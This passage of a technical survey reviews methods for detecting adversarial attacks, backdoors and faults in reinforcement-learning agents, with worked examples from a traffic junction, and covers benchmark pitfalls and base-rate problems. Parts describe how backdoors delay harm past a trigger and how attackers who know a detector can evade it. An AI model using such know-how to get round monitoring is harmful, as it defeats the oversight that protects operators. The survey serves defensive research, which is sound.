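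A targeted attack may be easier to detect. To teach the agent a particular action, the attacker has to time the rewards according to what the agent does, while delays from a slow network usually don't depend on the action. An engineer could use a log of delays to check for this dependence. The check would still produce false alarms, because heavy traffic could both change the agent's choices and slow the network. Sarkar and colleagues measured the damage but did not evaluate any detector of this kind.

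### Harm that comes after the trigger

Some detectors look for a backdoor by checking whether the reward drops when a suspected trigger appears. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) show in *BLAST* that this method can miss harm that comes after the trigger. They hid a backdoor in one member of a team of game-playing agents. The harmful behaviour began only after the trigger was complete and lasted 20 or 40 steps. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft, the team's win rate fell from about 96% to 3%.

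Fang and colleagues then tried BIRD, a detector designed for deep reinforcement learning. It reconstructs a likely trigger, shows it to the agents, and compares the resulting drop in reward with the largest drop in normal play. BIRD missed the backdoor in seven of nine combinations of map and learning algorithm. The researchers attribute these misses to the delay between the trigger and the harm.

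In a second game, most agents' rewards also stayed low for a while after the harmful behaviour ended, because the compromised agent had led its teammates into bad positions. A defender who examined the moment of lowest reward might therefore find every agent behaving normally.

Waiting longer after each suspected trigger would help detect delayed harm, but it also adds more ordinary variation in reward. Suppose an attack lowers the total reward by 10 points, and normal rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 per step. Over five steps, the loss is 2.2 standard deviations of the total reward, which stands out a little. Over 40 steps, it is only 0.8. Fang and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns across whole sequences of observations and actions, and call this an open challenge.

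### Signals that do not wait for reward

Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing missing or late rewards with a hindsight approximate reward that uses only states and actions. They feed it to a Bayesian change-point detector, which keeps updating the probability that the process has changed.

Suppose a simplified detector of this kind assumes a 1% chance of a change before each reading, and three readings in a row are each 20 times more likely after a change than before it. The probability that a change has happened rises to 17% after the first reading, 81% after the second and 99% after the third. The detector can therefore raise an alarm after a short run of odd readings without doing so after a single one.

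The detector recognised a range of changes in control tasks better than standard tests did, whether its input was the approximate or the expected reward. Shmakov and colleagues describe some changes as adversarial, but these experiments do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, also leave the reward out. They measure how well an agent's observations and actions predict what happens next, as a share of the total uncertainty in all three:

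$$P = \frac{I(S,A;\,S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The monitor raises an alarm when $P$ or one of three related measures moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level.

Hafez and colleagues ran 168 trials with 21 frozen agents controlling a simulated running robot, and disturbed them in eight ways, such as adding noise to the observations. Their monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances with a median delay of 42 time windows, while a reward monitor detected 44.0% with a median delay of 184.

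That comparison probably makes the new monitor look better than it is. Any alarm after the disturbance begins counts as a detection, and four measures are more likely than one to cross a threshold by chance. If the measures followed a bell curve and were independent of each other and from window to window, at least one false crossing would occur within 42 windows about a third of the time.

Both methods lose the main advantage of monitoring the reward, which is that the reward measures harm. A change in states and actions may be harmless, and an attacker who falsifies the observations also falsifies the monitors' input. Both methods would also be slow to detect the delayed rewards in Pong, because the game and the agent's moves stay normal until the agent has started to learn the wrong behaviour.

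## How do detectors look for attacks on a trained agent?

An attack on a trained agent's observations can leave traces long before the return falls. A false observation may not follow from the previous one, may make the policy behave oddly, or may lead the agent to take actions in an unusual order. Each detector below looks for a trace of this kind, using reference data from a policy that has finished training and is not under attack.

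Some researchers tested their detectors against attacks on agents playing video games, and others against faults such as noisy sensors or altered gravity. None of these tests required a detector to tell an attack from a fault.

### Predicting the next frame

A tiny perturbation of a video frame can change the policy's choice while the picture looks the same to a person. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector on this mismatch. They trained a network $G$ to predict the current frame from the last $m$ frames and the actions the agent took. The policy then runs twice, once on the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$ and once on the frame $x_t$ that actually arrived. The anomaly score is the total difference between the two sets of action probabilities:

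$$\hat{x}_t = G(x_{t-m},\dots,x_{t-1};\; a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad D_t = \sum_a \big|\,\pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t) - \pi(a \mid x_t)\,\big|$$

The score lies between 0 and 2. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the predicted frame and 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07 on the real one, the score is 0.10, which an imperfect prediction could easily cause. If the real frame produces 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 instead, the score is 1.40. Errors in the predicted background matter only if they would change what the agent does.

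Lin and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on five Atari games. To train the predictor, they collected a million frames per game, choosing 30% of the actions at random. They attacked half of all steps using three methods, changing each pixel by at most 0.3% of the brightness range, and counted a perturbation as an attack only if it changed the agent's action. Their detector generally did better than three others that were designed for image classifiers and examine one picture at a time.

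The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. Detection also depended heavily on the predictor, and in Pong it improved as the predicted frames became more accurate. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work better in games and controlled indoor robotics than in open surroundings, where the next frame is hard to predict.

Exploration should cause few false alarms, because the predictor has already learned from many random actions. Heavy snow in front of a traffic camera could cause many. Near-ties between actions could also cause many if the policy always takes the highest-valued action, because a slight error in the predicted frame can then change the choice and make the score jump to 2. After a policy update, engineers can put the new policy into the same detector, but they should reset the threshold. They also need to retrain the predictor if the agent now reaches scenes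 it rarely reached before.

### The order of the agent's actions

The detector in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) uses only the agent's actions, not its observations. In normal play, an agent's next action depends on its last one in a fairly regular way, and an attack tends to disturb this pattern.

The agent first plays 12 clean episodes, from which the detector estimates $p(a' \mid a)$, the probability that action $a'$ follows action $a$. Another 24 clean episodes show how far a normal episode strays from these probabilities, and the threshold is a high percentile of those distances. In operation, the detector builds up the same kind of table, $\hat{p}$, for the current episode and computes the KL divergence between the two, which one can write as

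$$D = \sum_{a,a'} \hat{p}(a,a')\,\ln\frac{\hat{p}(a' \mid a)}{p(a' \mid a)}$$

The detector raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for a set share of a time window. For example, if the junction agent normally keeps the current green 80% of the time and an attack reduces this to 50%, the divergence is about 0.22 nats.

Tekgul and Marchal tested the detector on three Atari games, with three learning algorithms and five attacks per game. They report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacked episodes that trigger an alarm. Both were perfect in all 15 combinations in Pong and in 12 of 15 in Freeway. Some attacks in Freeway changed as few as 20–30% of the actions in an episode, and the detector missed half of the episodes attacked with one of these.

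The detector raised too many false alarms in only one game, Breakout. With the deep Q-network agent, three in ten alarms were false for four of the five attacks. For the fifth, eight in ten were false and recall was only 20%.

Attacked games of Breakout can end after only 112 steps, so a useful alarm has to come early, when the detector has few actions to work with. A table estimated from a short episode differs from the long-run table by chance. With $K$ possible actions and $n$ recorded steps, the average divergence from chance alone is roughly

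$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2n}$$

With four actions, this is 0.10 nats after 60 steps, when the detector started scoring Breakout, and 0.015 nats after 400 steps, when it started scoring Pong. An agent that isn't under attack can therefore have a score nearly half as high as the attacked junction agent's early in an episode.

The good results also somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Tekgul and Marchal searched for the settings that gave the best balance of precision and recall for each game and agent. An operator who has never recorded an attack can't do this. They also note that an attacker who knows about the detector could interfere less often, though this would do less damage.

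This detector is probably the most sensitive to learning of those in this section, because any policy update that changes the agent's habits changes the reference. Refitting takes only 36 clean episodes, but an agent that is still learning may change its preferences many times in that time. At a junction, new traffic patterns would also trigger it, since a good controller responds by choosing its phases in a different order.

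### The curvature of the policy's loss

To mislead a policy, an attacker typically searches close to the true observation for a point where the policy prefers a wrong action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for a side effect of this search in the shape of the policy's loss. At an observed state $s$, let $a^*$ be the action that the policy ranks highest. The loss is

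$$J(s) = -\ln \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

which is low when the policy is confident. The detector shifts the observation by a small step $\eta$, keeps $a^*$ fixed, and compares the new loss with the value that a straight-line forecast would give:

$$L(s) = J(s+\eta) - \big[\,J(s) + \nabla J(s)\cdot\eta\,\big] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top}\nabla^2 J(s)\,\eta$$

A negative $L$ means the loss bends downwards along the step. In the games that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen studied, $L$ was generally negative at ordinary states and clearly higher at attacked ones. Unlike ordinary observations, attacked ones come from an attacker's search, which tends not to end where the loss bends sharply downwards because going a little further would usually improve the attack.

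Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove this for an idealised attacker who minimises a loss plus a penalty for distance from the true observation. If the attacker reaches an exact local minimum and the penalty's curvature is at most $c$, the loss has curvature of at least $-c$ in every direction at that point. Real attacks may not reach an exact minimum, so the proof helps explain why the detector works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

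To set the threshold, engineers record the mean and standard deviation of $L$ during a clean run. Say the mean is −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.01. At one state, the slope predicts a loss of 0.25 after the step and the true value is 0.21, so $L$ is −0.04, which is normal. At another state, the prediction is the same but the true value is 0.26, so $L$ is +0.01, five standard deviations above the mean.

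Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set the false-alarm rate to 1% of observations and tested the detector on seven Atari games:

| Attack | Detection rate, worst game to best |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (a single quick step) | 99.4–100% |
| DeepFool (looks for the nearest change of action) | 86.0–99.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner (looks for a very small effective change) | 71.3–98.8% |
| Elastic net (also favours changing few pixels) | 68.7–94.3% |
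| Carlini–Wagner, optimised to evade this detector | 38.1–84.9% |

For the last row, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and up to 30,000 optimisation steps, and searched for settings that made detection as rare as possible while reducing the attack's effect by at most 10%. The detection rate fell from 72% to 38% in Seaquest, but only from 99% to 85% in RoadRunner. When attacks used another method of evasion, a detector borrowed from image classification caught less than 2% of the attacked observations, while the curvature detector caught at least 86% of them.

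A detector that catches 38% of false observations has a better chance of catching an attack if the attacker needs many of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing five in a row would be about 9%. But misses on similar frames probably aren't independent, and false alarms also add up, at about ten per thousand clean observations.

The detector measures the network's curvature near each observation, so it shouldn't react just because the agent visits some familiar states more often. The detector's behaviour in unfamiliar states is harder to predict, because training shaped the network mainly around the states that the agent visited. The experiments compared attacks with ordinary play, so they don't show whether a benign shift would trigger the detector. Any update to the network can change its curvature, so engineers have to measure the mean and standard deviation again. This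 is fairly easy, because it takes a clean run and no training.

### Errors in predicting the next state

A transition model can show that an observation doesn't follow from the previous state and the agent's action. An earlier version of this idea, in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), predicted future observations from past ones and used a cumulative sum of the prediction errors to decide when to raise an alarm. It raised false alarms at roughly 10% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. At the junction, this rate would produce about 860 false alarms a day.

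They also found that the best prediction horizon depends on the fault. When a sensor drifts slowly, each step looks almost normal, and predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made the drift much easier to detect. But the longer horizon made a sudden sensor shutdown harder to detect, and it delays any alarm by at least the length of the horizon.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Several later papers use it as a baseline detector. PEDM consists of five neural networks, each of which takes the current state and action and predicts a bell curve for every component of the next state. The width of the curve represents randomness in the environment. Each network learns from a different random resample of the data, so disagreement between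 the networks indicates that data are scarce.

After every action, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, which makes 1,000 in all. For each draw $s'$, it computes the average squared difference from the state $s$ that actually followed, over the $n$ components of the state:

$$d(s', s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(s'_i - s_i)^2$$

The detector then has to reduce 1,000 errors to one score. If it uses the smallest error, a transition passes as normal as long as one of the predictions is close to what happened. For example, suppose the predicted queues range evenly from 4 to 12 cars. If the real queue is 12, the average squared error is about 21, four times as high as for a queue of 8, although both are within the predicted range. The smallest squared error is close to zero for both queues, but 64 for a queue of 20. Using the smallest error therefore avoids false alarms caused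 by ordinary randomness, but misses disturbances that stay within the spread of the predictions.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on simulated control tasks by changing the environment at a random moment in each episode. They argue that a detector should raise an alarm for severe disturbances but ignore those that barely affect the agent. PEDM roughly met this goal in a later comparison, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024). In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, its AUROC was 0.90–1.00 for severe disturbances and 0.59–0.82 for minor ones.

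Ignoring minor disturbances makes sense for faults but is risky for attacks, because an attacker can choose small disturbances that do serious harm. In the games that Tekgul and Marchal used, random noise hardly affected the agents, while attacks with the same perturbation budget destroyed their performance.

PEDM may also have only one good chance to detect a lasting attack, because the score can drop after the attack's first step. If an attacker adds two cars to every queue count, the first false count is two above the prediction. The next prediction starts from the inflated count, so it is also about two cars too high, and the error nearly disappears.

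Mechanical wear, bad weather and changes in how other road users behave can trigger alarms in a detector that uses a transition model, because they change how the environment responds. A policy update alone needn't trigger an alarm, but engineers have to retrain the model if the agent moves to states where data are scarce.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. An engineer collects scores from clean data and sorts them. With 999 clean scores, one further clean score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. If the detector raises an alarm only for scores above the 990th smallest, the chance of a false alarm is exactly 1% (ignoring ties). This works for any detector, good or bad, but the new score must come from the same conditions as the old ones, without any trend over time.

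Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, applied conformal methods to transitions. They trained five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it using the current state. Familiar transitions should give small reconstruction errors. To calibrate the detector, they let the agent take $M$ clean steps and sorted all $5M$ errors from smallest to largest. For a chosen $\delta$, the threshold is the error at position $5M\delta$, and the detector raises an alarm when all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold.

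They guarantee that the detector catches abnormal transitions with probability $1-\delta$. This is the opposite of the false-alarm guarantee in the example with 999 scores, and clean data alone can't support it. It also requires assuming that abnormal transitions are no easier to reconstruct than normal ones, an assumption an attacker would have good reason to violate.

The guarantee also brings many false alarms. With $\delta = 0.05$, about 95% of clean errors lie above the threshold. If the five networks' errors were independent, a clean transition would raise a false alarm about 77% of the time, and even more often if the errors rose and fell together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use five networks instead of one partly to reduce it.

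They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold and so doesn't test the guarantee. They ran 2,000 episodes in each of four control tasks and left half of the episodes unaltered. When they altered the environment or the agent's actions, their detector scored 0.73–0.81, compared with 0.65–0.80 for PEDM. It also recognised unfamiliar states in an unaltered environment, which ordinary transition models are not designed to do, with an AUROC of 0.77–0.94. This ability is useful but can also be a problem when an agent is still learning, because improvement often leads to unfamiliar states, which the detector may flag.

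Prashant and colleagues assume that the calibration data represent what the detector will later receive. A new policy can break this assumption even if the environment stays the same. For example, a detector might have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% in light traffic and 5.5% in heavy traffic. If 10% of the calibration data come from heavy traffic, the overall rate is 1%. If a new policy then leaves the junction in heavy traffic 30% of the time, the rate doubles to 2%, although every kind of transition is as predictable as before. Engineers therefore need new calibration data after each policy update, and those data would go out of date again if the agent kept learning.

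### Patterns over several steps

Dust on a camera lens distorts every image in the same way, so each image may follow quite naturally from the one before it. Nasvytis and colleagues argued that detectors which check one step at a time would miss disturbances of this kind, and they tested this with artificial noise. They first trained agents with noise that was independent from step to step. Partway through each test episode, they changed it to noise in which each value depended on an earlier one, for example

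$$Y_t = 0.95\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random number. PEDM was close to guessing: its AUROC averaged 0.51 on a series of pure noise and 0.59 when the noise affected the agents' observations.

Nasvytis and colleagues then built DEXTER, which treats the observations as a time series. For every component of the state, it takes the last ten readings and computes several hundred features, such as the maximum, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring readings. It passes these features to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that keep splitting the clean data until each example is on its own. Unusual examples need fewer splits, so a short path through the trees gives a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all components.

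DEXTER's AUROC was 0.83–0.89 on the series of pure noise. DEXTER was the best of four detectors in 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations and in 11 of 12 tests where the noise disturbed the environment.

A second version, DEXTER+C, applies the cumulative-sum rule to these scores, adding up their deviations from the average clean score with no further allowance for normal variation. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes. With strong correlated noise in the pole-balancing task, DEXTER+C took about 15 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM with the same kind of cumulative sum took 183–199, close to the whole episode. Both may have a true false-alarm rate above 1%, because the published procedure sets the threshold using a sum that can fall below zero, but the sum used in detection is never allowed to. If clean deviations behaved like a random walk, this would roughly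 double the rate.

For severe faults in the same task, the ranking was reversed. PEDM with a cumulative sum detected them in one to three steps, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. DEXTER also had a lower AUROC for severe faults than for minor ones, which Nasvytis and colleagues attribute to its need for a longer window of data. They suggest combining the two detectors. This would catch more kinds of disturbance but also produce the false alarms of both.

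DEXTER's successor is much simpler. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced its 794 features per window to two. One is the average of the last $w$ readings, and the other is the similarity between the latest reading and the rest:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\Big)$$

Here $s$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. With $s = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 10$, the queue counts 6, 5, 6, 5, 5 give a similarity of 0.82, while 5, 5, 5, 5, 9 give 0.002. DEEDEE was on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong earlier detectors and needed about 600 times less computation.

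Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect the same few simple statistics. This seems a fair reading of the standard tests, but the anomalies in those tests are faults and noise. An attacker who knew which two statistics the detector used could try to keep both normal.

Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE uses the agent's actions, so neither can identify when a reading changed because the agent did something different. At the junction, the average in DEEDEE's window falls the same way whether the agent has learned to shorten the queues or an attacker is hiding cars, and new traffic patterns change it too. Engineers have to refit both detectors after any update that noticeably changes the agent's behaviour, though refitting DEEDEE takes little computation.

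### Repairing the observation

An alarm is more useful if the agent can carry on afterwards. In Lin and colleagues' method, the agent replaces the suspicious frame with the predicted one and chooses its action from that. In the games they tested, agents kept performing well even when a large share of the frames was attacked. Choosing random actions after each alarm worked much less well.

Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt this defence and tested it against universal perturbations, in which the attacker prepares one disturbance in advance and adds it throughout the game. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the defence restored the agent's score to 21 when the attacker computed a new perturbation for every frame. Against three kinds of universal perturbation, the average scores were 0.7, 0.4 and −21, possibly because the same disturbance is present in all the earlier frames and the predictor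 copies some of it into the predicted frame. Tekgul and Marchal did not test this explanation.

When a defence repairs a flagged frame by replacing it with a predicted one, the harm from a false alarm depends on how good the prediction is. Replacing a genuine frame with a good prediction does little harm. In Freeway without any attack, the average score fell from 34 to 32 when the defence was active, and in Pong it did not fall. The harm can be much greater if the environment has really changed. For example, when a concert ends and a hundred cars arrive on a side road, a detector may flag the true queue as false, and the repair would replace it with the short queue that is usual at that hour. The agent would then ignore the traffic it most needed to handle. MDRC, the traffic-signal defence that rebuilds a plausible state, would have the same problem if the mechanism that triggers it made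 this mistake.

The predictor used for such a repair can stay in place after a policy update if the agent still meets similar situations. However, its predictions must be accurate enough for the agent to act on, which takes more accuracy than raising an alarm.

| Signal | Reference data needed | What it catches | What it confuses with an attack | After a policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between actions on the predicted and the real frame | Clean frames and actions, including random ones | Perturbations that change the agent's choice | New scenery, poor predictions, near-ties between actions | Reset the threshold; retrain the predictor if the agent reaches new scenes |
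| Order of actions | 36 clean episodes in the Atari tests | Frequent interference that changes many actions | New habits, new traffic patterns, the start of any episode | Refit |
| Curvature of the policy's loss | One clean run | Perturbations found by searching near the true observation | Possibly unfamiliar states; not tested | Measure the mean and spread again |
| Error of a transition model (PEDM) | Clean transitions under the trained policy | Large, sudden breaks in how the environment responds | Wear, weather, other road users, states with little data | Retrain if the agent moves to new states |
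| Reconstruction error with conformal calibration | Clean transitions, plus representative calibration data | Altered responses and unfamiliar states | Many normal transitions at strict settings; any change in the mix of states | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
| Features of recent readings (DEXTER, DEEDEE) | Clean observations under the trained policy | Disturbances that persist or build up over several steps | Improved behaviour, new demand, seasonal patterns | Refit |
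| Prediction followed by repair | An accurate predictor of the next observation | Perturbations that leave the prediction intact | Real but unexpected events, which it then hides from the agent | Check the predictor on the states the agent now visits |

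## What does an alarm prove when normal behaviour shifts too?

PEDM, DEXTER and several other detectors have high published scores, but the way researchers run a test can inflate the score. Even a detector that works well shows only that the data are unusual. An operator still has to judge how likely it is that an attacker caused this.

### Scores that rise without a fault

A common way to test a detector is to let a trained agent run normally, introduce a fault partway through the episode, and check whether the anomaly scores are higher afterwards. But a healthy agent's scores often drift upwards during an episode, so later steps can score higher even if the fault has no effect.

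Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem with matched-time comparison. They run the agent twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. They then compare the two runs' scores over the same steps after the fault begins, rather than comparing the faulty run with its own earlier steps.

Suppose a healthy agent's scores over six steps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a fault that starts at step 4 has no effect on them. The last three scores are all higher than the first three, so a before-and-after comparison gives an AUROC of 1. The clean twin also scores 4, 5 and 6 over the last three steps, so the matched-time AUROC is 0.5 (a tie counts as half). If the fault had raised each of the last three scores by 1.5, the matched-time AUROC would be 8/9, or about 0.89. The before-and-after comparison would still give 1, so it can't show whether the fault changed the scores.

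Mittag and colleagues included this comparison in OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026. They used one frozen deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft in episodes of up to 500 steps. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes, then injected each of nine kinds of fault into 20 episodes, a third of the way through. Five faults changed the recorded observations after the flight, for instance by adding noise or replacing each reading with an older one. The other four, such as an engine that keeps repeating an old command, acted during the flight, so the agent responded to them.

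One detector, which estimates how quickly nearby trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 in the before-and-after comparison and 0.54 in the matched-time one. It still scored 0.81 when the last two-thirds of entirely clean episodes were labelled as anomalous, so it was mostly telling late steps from early ones. PEDM and four other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same clean episodes. The bias can also go the other way: a detector that measures state rarity scored only 0.38, so a before-and-after test would underrate it. PEDM came first in the matched-time comparison with an average of 0.874, compared with 0.935 in the before-and-after one.

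### The larger test

In a follow-up in November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. When they repeated the check on entirely clean runs, eight of the detectors, including PEDM and the researchers' own new one, found "anomalies" in the later steps. But all 15 did better than chance in the matched-time comparison, so the usual test exaggerates the detectors' skill, though they do have some.

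Researchers can also make a detector look better than it is by choosing fault severities that suit it. To prevent this, Mittag and colleagues set the severity of each fault before running any detector, using only the fault's effect on the data. Of 54 combinations of task and fault, 15 failed this step, for example because a higher setting produced a smaller effect. The main results cover the four faults that passed in every task: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the range of all readings, and a stuck actuator.

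These precautions greatly changed at least one conclusion. In a pilot that used one policy and the before-and-after comparison, letting the new detector use the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09, but in the full test the gain was 0.01.

The new detector checks how well each transition fits two models, one that predicts forwards in time and one that predicts backwards. It compares the result with the normal level for that time step and averages over the last 20 steps. Its AUROC of 0.958 was the highest of the 15, ahead of PEDM's 0.917. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps, it also flagged 12.8% of clean steps, while PEDM flagged 22.0%. (A version without the backward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so the researchers recommend that one.)

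At the junction, a false alarm rate of 12.8% would mean about 1,100 false alarms a day, so an operator would choose a stricter threshold. With the threshold that Mittag and colleagues set from clean data, the detector still flagged about 5% of clean steps, or about 430 a day. It took an average of 11 steps to raise its first alarm after a fault began.

AUROC is a poor guide to how soon a detector will raise an alarm. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM ranked anomalous steps best but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score in the clean validation data, and few anomalous scores exceeded it. PEDM never raised an alarm for one fault, which changed the spacecraft's movement only when the agent fired the main engine.

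Delayed observations were also hard to detect. The best AUROC for them in OOD-RL-Bench was 0.70, and the new detector in the follow-up reached about 0.68 in the two tasks that included this fault. A delayed reading is a real reading from a few steps earlier, so it looks plausible on its own.

All these tests used injected faults that were not designed to evade a detector, so the scores probably overstate how well the detectors would catch a deliberate attack. The tests also used frozen policies, so the scores don't apply to an agent that is still learning.

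Matched-time comparison works only for testing detectors, because a real junction has no attack-free copy to compare against. The nearest substitute is a record of normal scores at the same point in earlier episodes, such as 8 a.m. on previous mornings. Mittag and colleagues found that using such a record, instead of one overall average, raised the new detector's AUROC by 0.009 and made its alarms come about 16 steps earlier. But like any fixed reference, the record goes out of date if the agent is still learning.

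### How many alarms are attacks?

Suppose one episode in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attacked episodes and 3% of the others. In a million episodes there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 30,000 of the 999,900 episodes without an attack, so about one alarm in 300 comes from an attack.

In general, if $b$ is the share of episodes with an attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

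$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.3%, about one alarm in 31 would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, roughly the same as the rate of attacks.

In a city with 1,000 junctions, where each day at each junction counts as one episode, engineers would get about 30 false alarms every day and one real attack every ten days. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead operators to ignore a detector. The attack rate of one in 10,000 episodes is only an illustration, and the true rate could be much lower, or could jump if someone began targeting the city's traffic lights.

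The alarm is still useful evidence. It is 33 times as likely in an attacked episode as in any other (0.99 ÷ 0.03), so it raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 300. A second alarm from an independent, equally accurate detector would raise it to about 1 in 10, and a third to almost 80%.

But alarms caused by a benign shift are not independent. After a concert, for instance, the queue counts are unusual, the agent chooses its phases in an unusual order, and the transition model predicts badly, so three detectors may raise an alarm for the same harmless reason. A benign shift can also make every detector less reliable for weeks. If a policy update raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 30%, only about one alarm in 3,000 is real until engineers refit the detector.

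Some alarms without an attacker do have a real fault behind them. Say that 20 of the 10,000 episodes contain a fault, such as a dead sensor, and that the detector catches 99% of these too. The 10,000 episodes then produce about 320 alarms: one for the attack, 20 for faults, and about 300 for nothing in particular. Better detectors could get rid of most of the 300, but the 20 would remain, because

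$$\frac{\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm})}{\Pr(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack})}{\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fault})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{attack})}{\Pr(\text{fault})}$$

If a detector catches attacks and faults equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds of an attack versus a fault stay at 1 to 20 after the alarm.

An alarm may not identify which component failed. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector that measures each state's rarity did best at catching the stuck engine. Mittag and colleagues caution that it reacted to the unusual positions and speeds that followed, which many other causes could produce, and not to the engine fault itself.

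To tell an attack from a fault, an operator needs a sign that is much more common in one than in the other.

### Is harm a sign of malice?

A small or odd change that ruins an agent's performance might point to an attacker, since an accidental change isn't chosen to do harm. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence for this idea. It studies an attacker who controls an opponent in a game and can affect what the victim observes only by moving the opponent's body.

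The players were simulated robots whose policies were frozen after long training against each other. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while one trained specifically to beat this runner won 86%. The specially trained blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The runner had never met such an opponent, so it might have failed only because the situation was unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues checked this with opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in a wrestling game. They also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and estimated how likely it would be against a normal opponent. The activity recorded against the adversarial opponent was the least likely, but the activity recorded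 against the random one was only slightly more likely.

A detector that measures unfamiliarity would therefore give both opponents similar scores, even though one was almost harmless and the other won most of its games. An unfamiliar situation is better evidence of an attack when the agent's performance also collapses.

The sign was not reliable in every game, though. In a penalty shootout, random or lifeless opponents could win 30–50% of the time, so a victim can do badly against an opponent with no plan. In the wrestling game, normal opponents other than the reference looked as unfamiliar as the random one, so a detector could raise an alarm just because the victim faced a new normal opponent.

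Gleave and colleagues also showed that the harm comes from what the runner sees of its opponent. They hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner then lost 78% of its games against a normal blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversarial blocker.

After an incident at a junction, engineers could rerun the morning in a simulator, replace one lane's counts with typical values, and see whether the agent does better. If it does, those counts were probably causing the harm. But the result would be the same if the lane's detector had broken and was sending nonsense, so the test can't show whether the harmful counts came from an attack or a fault.

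### Do attacks and accidents expose different weaknesses?

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the weaknesses that attacks and natural changes expose in agents playing Atari games. At any state, there is a direction in which a tiny change to the picture most quickly turns the policy away from its preferred action. This direction is the gradient of the policy's loss, the same loss whose curvature Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used to detect attacks. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at state $i$. Over a set $S$ of $n$ states, Korkmaz computes

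$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,g_i^{\top}$$

and takes the direction $G_S$, of length 1, for which $G_S^{\top}\mathcal{L}(S)\,G_S$ is largest. This is the weakness that the states in $S$ share most strongly. To compare the normal states $S$ with the states $S'$ from a disturbed game, Korkmaz uses the ratio

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{G_{S'}^{\top}\,\mathcal{L}(S)\,G_{S'}}{G_{S}^{\top}\,\mathcal{L}(S)\,G_{S}}$$

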